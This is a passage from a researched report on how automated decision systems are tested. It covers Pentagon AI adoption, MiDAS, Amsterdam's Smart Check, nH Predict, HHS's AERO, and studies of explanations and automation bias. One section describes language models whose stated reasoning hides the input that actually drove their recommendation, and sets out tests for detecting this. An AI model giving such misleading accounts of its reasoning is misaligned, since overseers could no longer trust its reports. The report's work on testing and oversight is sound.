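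These answers can't be turned into a rate for the whole department, because GAO selected the ten projects deliberately. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Some projects were also at an early stage, when officials may not yet have settled the requirements. Six of the ten officials reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, since finding risks is one of the purposes of testing. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because a system that will face an adapting enemy needs monitoring, and someone has to plan in advance which data to collect and who will look at them.

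The Responsible AI Division, which should help these projects, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete. A council for sharing experience across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The department has also not finished defining who does what in its AI work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended this guidance, and officials now expect to finish it by April 2027.

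### The case for speed

The department's leaders acknowledge that faster adoption carries risk. In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Buying a weapon before all the evidence is available may waste money or introduce faults, but troops who wait years for it fight with something worse in the meantime. In a January 2026 speech, he described military AI as a race and argued that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

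The department's *AI Acceleration Strategy*, released the same month, turned this view into procedures. Kane and Chaudhry report that it requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, also calls for new models within about a month and for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". One of its four pillars is assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust, controllable and lawful.

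The argument is strongest where delay does measurable harm. If a new model recognises covered vehicles that the old one misses, every month of extra testing leaves troops with the old model's errors. Test results also lose value as the enemy adapts, so a two-year evaluation could give a very precise estimate of how well the software works against outdated camouflage. Some rules probably also needed to be removed. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that removing non-statutory barriers was long overdue.

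### The critics' reply

Kane and Chaudhry object that the department has accelerated AI adoption without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026, it increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, with no matching growth in evaluation staff or infrastructure. NSPM-11 includes assurance as a goal, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, it doesn't make any office responsible for assurance or fund that work. They add that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

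They also argue that rushed testing can slow adoption. If testers haven't found out when a model fails, operators discover its failures in the field, stop trusting it and work around it. The opposite risk is automation bias, where operators trust the system too much, especially when a recommendation is fluent and gives exact coordinates. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be considered the same thing. That is true of much testing, because a program that confuses ambulances with troop carriers kills the wrong people and wastes missiles. It's less true of checks that delay a strike to look for civilians, because commanders may have to give up some speed.

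What the department can test in a month depends on what it has prepared. If it already holds 3,000 labelled images from varied conditions, it can run a new model on them several times within days and compare the errors with those of the old model. But a month is too short to recruit a unit, train its soldiers, stage an exercise against an adapting opponent and analyse the results, at least for every release. If each of the eight suppliers released a new model every three months, the department would have to evaluate 32 a year, or one about every 11 days.

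One way to reconcile the two sides would be to make the deadline depend on how the model is used. The department could adopt a new model within 30 days to summarise maintenance reports, where people can correct most errors easily. For target recommendations, it could run the new model in a silent trial alongside the old one until an operational test was complete. This would require the staff and test data that the critics say are missing. It would also need a rule that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive, which only Congress can make. GAO has asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track programmes.

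## Testing scoring systems in welfare, insurance and lending

Banks, insurers and benefits agencies have far more real cases to test on than armies do, but their own decisions determine which outcomes they see. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. A benefits agency finds fraud only in the claims its staff investigate, and an insurer seldom reviews a refusal unless the patient appeals. Researchers call this the selective labels problem (a label is the recorded right answer for a case).

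Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and lends to the 700 people with the best scores, of whom 35 (5%) default. If 60 of the 300 refused applicants (20%) would have defaulted, the score separates the two groups well. If only 15 (5%) would have defaulted, the refused applicants were as likely to repay as the accepted ones, and the bank turned away 285 good borrowers. The bank's records would be the same in both cases, so it can't use them to tell which is true or to test how a new model would perform on people the old one refused.

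### What successful appeals show

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege that patients won about 90% of appeals and that fewer than one in 500 appealed. If a hypothetical insurer issued 100,000 denials and exactly one in 500 was appealed, a 90% success rate would mean 180 reversals from 200 appeals. Even assuming that the 180 reversed denials were wrong and the 20 upheld ones were right, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because nobody has checked the other 99,800.

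Narrowing that range requires an assumption about who appeals. Suppose a wrongly denied patient is r times as likely to appeal as a rightly denied one. Wrong denials outnumber right ones by 9 to 1 among the appeals, so their ratio among all denials is 9 to r, and the share of all denials that were wrong is 9/(9 + r).

| Value of r | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 90% |
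| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 10% |
| 891 | 1% |

Even the last row is possible. It would mean that 180 of 1,000 wrongly denied patients appealed, compared with 20 of 99,000 rightly denied ones. Patients with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which raises r, but the sickest patients may be least able to, which lowers it. A reversal may also rest on a document the insurer had not seen, in which case the original denial was reasonable on the evidence available. The appeal figures are a good reason to examine the unappealed denials but can't replace that examination.

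### Collecting the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is a random audit. If the insurer picks 300 unappealed denials at random and expert reviewers find 60 of them wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 25%. Those 300 reviews are much better evidence about the unappealed denials than the 200 appeals are.

Fraud systems need the same check on the cases they do not flag. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, investigates the 500 that its software flags, and finds 200 frauds. The positive predictive value is 40%, but the sensitivity is unknown. If staff then check a random 500 of the 9,500 unflagged claims and find 10 frauds, the agency can estimate that about 190 frauds went unflagged and that the sensitivity is 51%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 10 frauds, and the interval is about 37% to 69%. Random checks also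 burden people whom nobody suspects, so an agency should start with records it already holds and avoid home visits.

A bank can lend to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it makes 200 such loans of $1,000 and 30 borrowers default, it loses at most $30,000 and learns that the default rate in this group is roughly 10% to 21%. Applicants just below the cut-off are the cheapest to test, and another equally accurate model might have accepted them. However, their results don't apply to people with much lower scores.

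Reviewers who can see the software's answer may simply follow it. To test for this with a blind second decision, the organisation mixes flagged and unflagged cases and hides the scores. If staff judge 40% of flagged claims to be fraudulent when they can see the flag, but only 25% of similar claims when they can't, the flag is affecting their judgement.

Back-testing means building a model on records up to a certain date and running it on later ones. This is cheap and harms nobody, but the later records have the same gaps as the earlier ones, because a claim that nobody investigated has no recorded outcome. An agency has to re-examine a sample of those claims to find the missing outcomes.

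In a pilot that runs alongside the existing process, staff and software assess every incoming claim separately. Investigators then check the claims that either flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. The comparison is fair because both assess the same people in the same months. If the software replaces the staff during the pilot, the agency can only compare its results with those from an earlier period, when the applicants and rules may have differed.

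### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used its MiDAS system to decide fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. In a lawsuit brought by claimants, Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* that the system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had written.

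When MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages that employers reported and the benefits that a person claimed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a default finding of intentional fraud. People who did answer could receive the same finding by choosing certain options, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The program could not determine intent. It then issued a demand for repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from tax refunds and wages. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer a questionnaire in her online account, and the agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

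Some of the discrepancies arose because the agency sometimes spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, would appear to have earned about $460 every week, including the weeks of unemployment.

The best-known error rate for MiDAS is 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that this figure came from a review of only some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them.

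*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports a lower figure from the final review, which covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed about 70% of them overall, including 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken part. The gap doesn't prove that staff prevented half the errors, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, and the court found that staff could apply the same logic trees as the computer.

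The 85% is the share of fraud findings that the agency later withdrew. It isn't the share of people who owed nothing, because in most reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud the state. Some reversals also reflect missing evidence. In its interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that 72% of reversals concerned averaged wages. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't do.

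The Michigan Talent Investment Agency counted 4,955 fraud findings from the same period that went through appeals, or about 7% of the total. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, many claimants learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline had passed, because of errors in notifying them.

Checking ten randomly chosen fraud findings could have exposed the problem. With an error rate of 85%, at least five of the ten would be wrong more than 99% of the time. A tester could also have invented a claimant who had made an honest mistake, filled in the questionnaire as that person, and checked whether any truthful answers avoided a finding of fraud.

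The agency stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies. In the claimants' lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, two agency supervisors won on appeal. Sutton (2023) held that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law, which is a separate question from whether the fraud findings were correct.

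### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, much more thoroughly before adopting it. The model was meant to take over from caseworkers the first screening of benefit applications, which selects the ones to send to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, but a flag did not mean a refusal.

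Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each input affects the score. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes its 15 inputs, which included assets and previous benefits but left out gender, nationality and age. The training data were 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned only from people the city had already chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

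The city's first version gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of the group's blameless applicants that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the group's flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because the model's flags on them were more often mistaken. Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

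When groups have different true rates, an imperfect model generally cannot treat them equally on every measure at once, and the city had to decide which mattered most. Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A model that made no mistakes would wrongly flag no one in either group, so the last three measures would all be equal across the groups.

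The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications and gave them new labels, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. Caseworkers had a different bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other cases. The difference in wrong flags almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms,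 claimed that the model chose cases better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

The live pilot in 2023 contradicted both claims. Over nearly 1,600 applications, Smart Check increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, which reversed the bias of the first version. Lighthouse Reports also found that Smart Check wrongly flagged parents more often, a group the city had not checked.

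The excess of investigations probably arose because the city had kept a flagging threshold suited to training data in which justified cases were common. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. In a hypothetical pilot where the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points. A pilot of 1,600 people therefore can't settle questions about small groups.

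The published accounts differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's register entry mentions only that staff checked the model's labels. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody can tell whether caseworkers would also have wrongly flagged more women during those months.

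In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for the pilot, stopped it. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to continue testing for perhaps another 12 months. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultants Deloitte. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the project from the start. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better test results would not have resolved that objection.

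The pilot worked as a test before release should, because its results led the city to withdraw the model. But the city then went back to relying on caseworkers. Its own analysis had found their decisions to be biased, and it had made no comparable effort to correct that bias.

### The nH Predict litigation

The two sides in the lawsuit over nH Predict disagree about whether the tool makes decisions. The families of two deceased patients filed the suit in November 2023. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to deny coverage in violation of patients' insurance agreements. They also claim that the tool overrode doctors' decisions.

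UnitedHealth denies this. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from the trade publication Becker's, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that staff use the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the terms of the patient's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The company says the lawsuit "has no merit".

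Most of the rulings so far concern access to evidence. In September 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to split evidence collection into two stages. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, also from Becker's, reports that on 9 March 2026 the court granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* adds that the company got an extra month because some records went back nearly nine years. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action, in which they would represent all affected patients.

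In August 2026 the two sides were also arguing over UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a filed-rate defence, which can prevent customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs object in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company could have raised it months earlier. The court had not yet ruled on whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials.

Independent clinicians could help resolve the dispute by reviewing past cases without seeing the forecast. They would take a random sample, including cases that were not appealed, and decide from the medical record and the plan's terms how long coverage should have lasted. If UnitedHealth's actual end dates mostly matched the clinicians' dates, even where the forecast differed, that would support the company. If the actual end dates followed the forecast even where the clinicians would have continued coverage,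 the tool was shaping decisions.

### AERO and the re-reading of old audits

In May 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) launched the Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight initiative (AERO). Organisations that spend at least $1 million a year in federal funds must undergo a "single audit", which examines their accounts and their compliance with funding rules. AERO uses AI to analyse at least five years of these audits across all 50 states. *HHS Expands Use of AI in Detection of Healthcare Fraud*, a summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, mentions tools like ChatGPT.

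HHS says it needs the programme because earlier enforcement failed. It found that hundreds of grant recipients had not submitted required audits, some more than two years overdue, and that others had left serious weaknesses in their financial controls uncorrected for five years or longer. It says it will work with organisations that want to fix their problems. It may withhold payments from the others, refuse to cover their costs, end their grants or try to bar them from future funding.

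An article in the National Law Review criticises the programme, saying that AERO will "re-score" old audits, a word that HHS does not use in its announcement. The article argues that a sanction based on an unexplained AI output could be "arbitrary and capricious", the ground on which US courts overturn poorly reasoned agency decisions. Courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, so HHS could not justify the sanction later with a new explanation. The article also argues that if the AI changes the standard for compliance, HHS should have published the new standard and invited comments, and should not apply it to past years.

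The strength of these objections depends on how HHS uses the output. Feldesman's *HHS To Use Artificial Intelligence Tools To Track Grantee Compliance*, another law firm's account, describes AERO mainly as a way to track late audits and unresolved findings. Anyone can check the dates to confirm that an audit is two years late, and the duty to submit it is long-standing. The objections would be much stronger if HHS cut a hospital's funding because a language model rated an old weakness as more serious than the original auditor had.

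HHS has published little that would help a hospital judge the tool's accuracy. Neither its launch announcement nor its web page on single audits gives an error rate, a test set or a procedure for checking the AI's output. National Law Review's *HHS's AERO Initiative* (2026) advises hospitals to request the methodology and any validation studies under the Freedom of Information Act before responding to a letter from the programme.

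Part of AERO should be easier to test than a fraud score, because every submitted audit report can be checked, whether or not the AI flagged it. HHS could have two accountants read a random sample of reports without seeing the AI's output and record which weaknesses remained unresolved. If they found no missed weaknesses in 300 unflagged reports, the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged reports with a missed weakness would be about 1%. HHS would also need to run the same reports through the AI several times to see how often its classifications change. These tests would cover only how well the AI reads the reports. HHS also wants to know whether the original audits were rigorous enough, and to find weaknesses that an auditor missed, it would have to check the organisation's own accounts.

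## Whether explanations and human reviewers can make up for missing tests

An organisation that hasn't tested its system properly can still offer an explanation of each output and have a person approve it. Either safeguard might catch a mistake in an individual case, even if nobody knows how often the system makes mistakes. Most experiments on whether this works have had discouraging results so far.

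### The dispute over interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions should rely on interpretable models, which people can follow, such as a short list of rules. She thinks this usually sacrifices little or no accuracy when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS, the American reoffending score, needs more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. The extra inputs also create more chances for error. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

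Interpretability can improve accuracy. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, it found faults in the data, and correcting them improved performance much more.

The philosopher Alex John London disagrees. Hatherley and colleagues quote him calling a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", since a less accurate model may miss more illnesses. Some convincing explanations in medicine have also turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise.

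In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that physicians can trust the results of an opaque system if there is good evidence that it is reliable. This evidence consists of validation, checks that the results don't depend on quirks of the model, a record of successful use, and expert judgement. They add that a physician who trusts a result must still decide what to do about it. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor who puts safety first may give antibiotics immediately, while another with the same priority may wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects.

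The two sides disagree partly about how much accuracy developers lose by using an interpretable model. A developer can measure this by training both kinds of model on the same records and testing them on later cases. London's objection does not apply where the interpretable model is equally accurate. Rudin believes that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them.

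They also disagree about what people need to contest an output. A benefit claimant whose file contains the wrong income needs to know that income affected the score and which figure the agency used. Knowing that the system is 95% accurate doesn't help the claimant find that error. Judges need to know which factors a score leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not realise that they have to take it into account separately. Durán and Jongsma argue that a physician has to explain the treatment options to a patient but not the algorithm, just as physicians use MRI scanners without fully understanding them. An official who must give reasons for a refusal therefore needs more access to the model than a physician who uses a prediction as one piece of evidence.

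Hatherley and colleagues object that London too quickly infers benefit from accuracy, because patients gain nothing from a system that clinicians ignore. Suppose an opaque alert catches 85% of ill patients and a readable one catches 80%, but clinicians act on 50% of the opaque alerts and 80% of the readable ones. The opaque alert leads to action for 42.5% of ill patients and the readable one for 64%. Only a trial with clinicians can show whether they respond this way.

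Neither side's argument removes the need for tests. London, Durán and Jongsma all rely on evidence of reliability, which an untested system doesn't have. Readable models can fail too, as Michigan's MiDAS and Amsterdam's Smart Check did, but they make some faults easier to find. For example, a doctor who saw that the lung-infection model lowered its risk estimate for asthmatics could have questioned it before anyone ran a test.

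### How one program explains another

Developers often keep the opaque model and add a second program to explain its outputs. One common method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), takes a single case, makes many copies with small changes to the inputs, and runs the opaque model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in this sum are the explanation, so a large weight on breathing rate means that small changes in breathing rate moved the model's score a lot.

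Suppose an invented alert uses only a patient's temperature:

| Temperature | 35°C | 36°C | 37°C | 38°C | 39°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 25% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 25% |

The program explains the score of a patient at 37°C by fitting a straight line to these five points. The scores rise equally on both sides of 37°C, so the best line is flat and the program reports that temperature has no effect. It will give this explanation every time, even though temperature is the only thing that affects the score, so a stable explanation can be completely wrong.

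A tester could detect this failure by comparing the line with the alert's scores, since the line is flat at 15% and the alert gives the patient 5%. But an explanation can reproduce a model's scores well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in her data. A second model that used race could match most of the first model's predictions and produce the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the first model never used race. Rudin criticises ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS for a similar inference.

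Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output, but they don't show how the model used those parts. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog has essentially the same heatmap for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

A more direct check is to change the factor named in the explanation and run the opaque system again. If the explanation given for a decision is the claimant's district, the tester can change only the district and see whether the decision changes.

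### The written reasoning of a language model

The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be what determined that answer. Suppose an insurer's model reads a claim that includes the note "previous request refused". It recommends refusal in all ten runs, each time citing a lack of medical need. A tester deletes the note, changes nothing else, and the model recommends payment in all ten runs. The note changed the recommendation, but none of the explanations mentioned it. The tester can also alter the written reasoning halfway through and let the model continue. If the recommendation never changes, it probably doesn't depend on that reasoning.

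Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite earlier evidence that models' explanations can fail to reflect how they reached their decisions, which makes those explanations little help in checking the reasoning. In their experiment, GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning accepted a right diagnosis 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time when it was incorrect. They may have recognised the disease from the scan, but the faulty reasoning did not deter them. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so testers should repeat such checks on the model in use.

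### Clinicians who receive biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a large randomised experiment on whether explanations help clinicians notice bad advice. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short case descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

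University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which each clinician first saw two cases without AI to establish a baseline. They then saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps as well. One model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which should have been a warning.

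| Advice | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). A modest benefit is still possible, but the explanations clearly didn't make up for the loss. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. Training or explanations in words might improve the results.

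These figures also show why explanations can't replace tests. If the effects stay the same when good and biased advice are mixed, the model without heatmaps does more harm than good once over about 20% of its advice is biased. With heatmaps, the limit is about 33%, though the difference could be due to chance. With or without heatmaps, a hospital has to test the model to find out how much of its advice is biased.

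Smaller experiments have also found little benefit from simple explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs. AI suggestions significantly changed their prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase the effect. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were also unrelated to whether the explanations affected their prescriptions, so a satisfaction survey is a poor test of that effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

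### Whether better explanations help

Spitzer and colleagues tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked alone, and the other groups received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

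Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% for those who saw only a diagnosis. The researchers still conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Asking GPT-4 to reason also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so the radiologists received better advice. When the researchers analysed only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. But this excluded the cases where the format could matter most, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning. The experiment supports asking a model for its reasoning, but it is weak evidence that people use the reasoning to catch errors.

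The list of five diagnoses may have been harmful. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats, but a hospital shouldn't assume that offering alternatives will make its staff more critical.

Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but not enough to make them reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These specialists showed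 automation bias in their usual kind of work, although they knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers.

### Testing the person and the system together

People respond to advice in ways that are hard to predict, so a tester needs results for the person alone, the system alone and the two together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A hospital that had tested only the model would have expected a much larger benefit.

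In these studies, the researchers had already selected the relevant facts for each written case, whereas a physician on a ward has to find them, so the results don't show that hospitals should remove the physician. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static cases or structured tasks like these. A joint test should therefore use the real screens, records and workload wherever possible.

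Whether review reduces errors depends on more than the number of errors that people catch, because reviewers also overrule correct outputs. If a system is wrong in a share e of cases, reviewers correct a share c of its errors, and they wrongly overrule a share f of its correct outputs, then:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

| System's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Correct outputs overruled (f) | Error rate after review |
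|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 6% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 2.5% |

The same reviewers can reduce the errors of a system that is wrong 10% of the time and more than double the errors of one that is wrong 1% of the time. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are much more serious than the ones they add, for example if they stop a fatal dose but delay a few harmless ones.

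To measure c, the tester has to insert known errors. If reviewers correct 20 out of 40, the estimate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 66%. The inserted errors should include mistakes the system has made and systematic ones like the age bias in Jabbour's experiment. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares erroneous advice with error-free advice. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, requires that graders not know which kind of advice each physician received.

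The share of wrong outputs also matters, because reviewers who meet one error in 100 at work may be less watchful than those who meet nearly one in three in a test. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the outputs after the first ten cases were wrong. A hospital could instead test its reviewers by inserting a few errors into routine work over several months, with a second person ready to stop each one before it affects a patient.

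Testers can check explanations in a similar way. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the explanations of insulin doses without telling the clinicians. If clinicians decide equally well with shuffled and genuine explanations, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

### When a signature is not a review

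An organisation should also record how long each review takes. If an insurer's doctor signs 3,000 denials in an eight-hour day, each denial gets an average of 9.6 seconds. The physicians in Goh's trial spent about nine minutes on each written case. The tasks differ, but nobody can read a medical record and compare it with a policy in 9.6 seconds. If the doctor signs denials in batches, some claims may not have been opened at all, and the average would not show this.

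A good review can be quick. For example, a person can confirm in seconds that an insurer has received the same invoice twice. The tester should therefore time several careful reviewers on a sample of each kind of claim, and use those times to decide which reviews are suspiciously fast. The system's log should also record whether the reviewer opened the evidence. A long review is only weak evidence of a careful one, so the organisation still needs to know how many of the inserted errors reviewers caught.

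### Conditions for useful review

Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the system lacks. A nurse can see that a patient looks grey, and a caseworker can phone a claimant about a strange wage record. Michigan's staff added less protection when they applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, because they could repeat its mistakes. Reviewers also need to know which facts the system has already counted, so that they can use their extra information properly.

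Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the output can't simply copy it, and the organisation can see how often they change their minds. But advice may help less when it comes late. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses significantly if physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards. A hospital that wants protection from the system's errors should ask for the physician's judgement first. One that mainly wants the system to suggest diagnoses that physicians overlook should show the output early and rely on other checks for errors.

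Staff also need the authority to disagree. The reported 1% target at naviHealth would have made it hard for staff to correct the nH Predict forecast, however much time they had. Blind second decisions can reveal such pressure if reviewers disagree with the system far more often in them than in their normal work.

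## Keeping records of decisions and establishing who answers for errors

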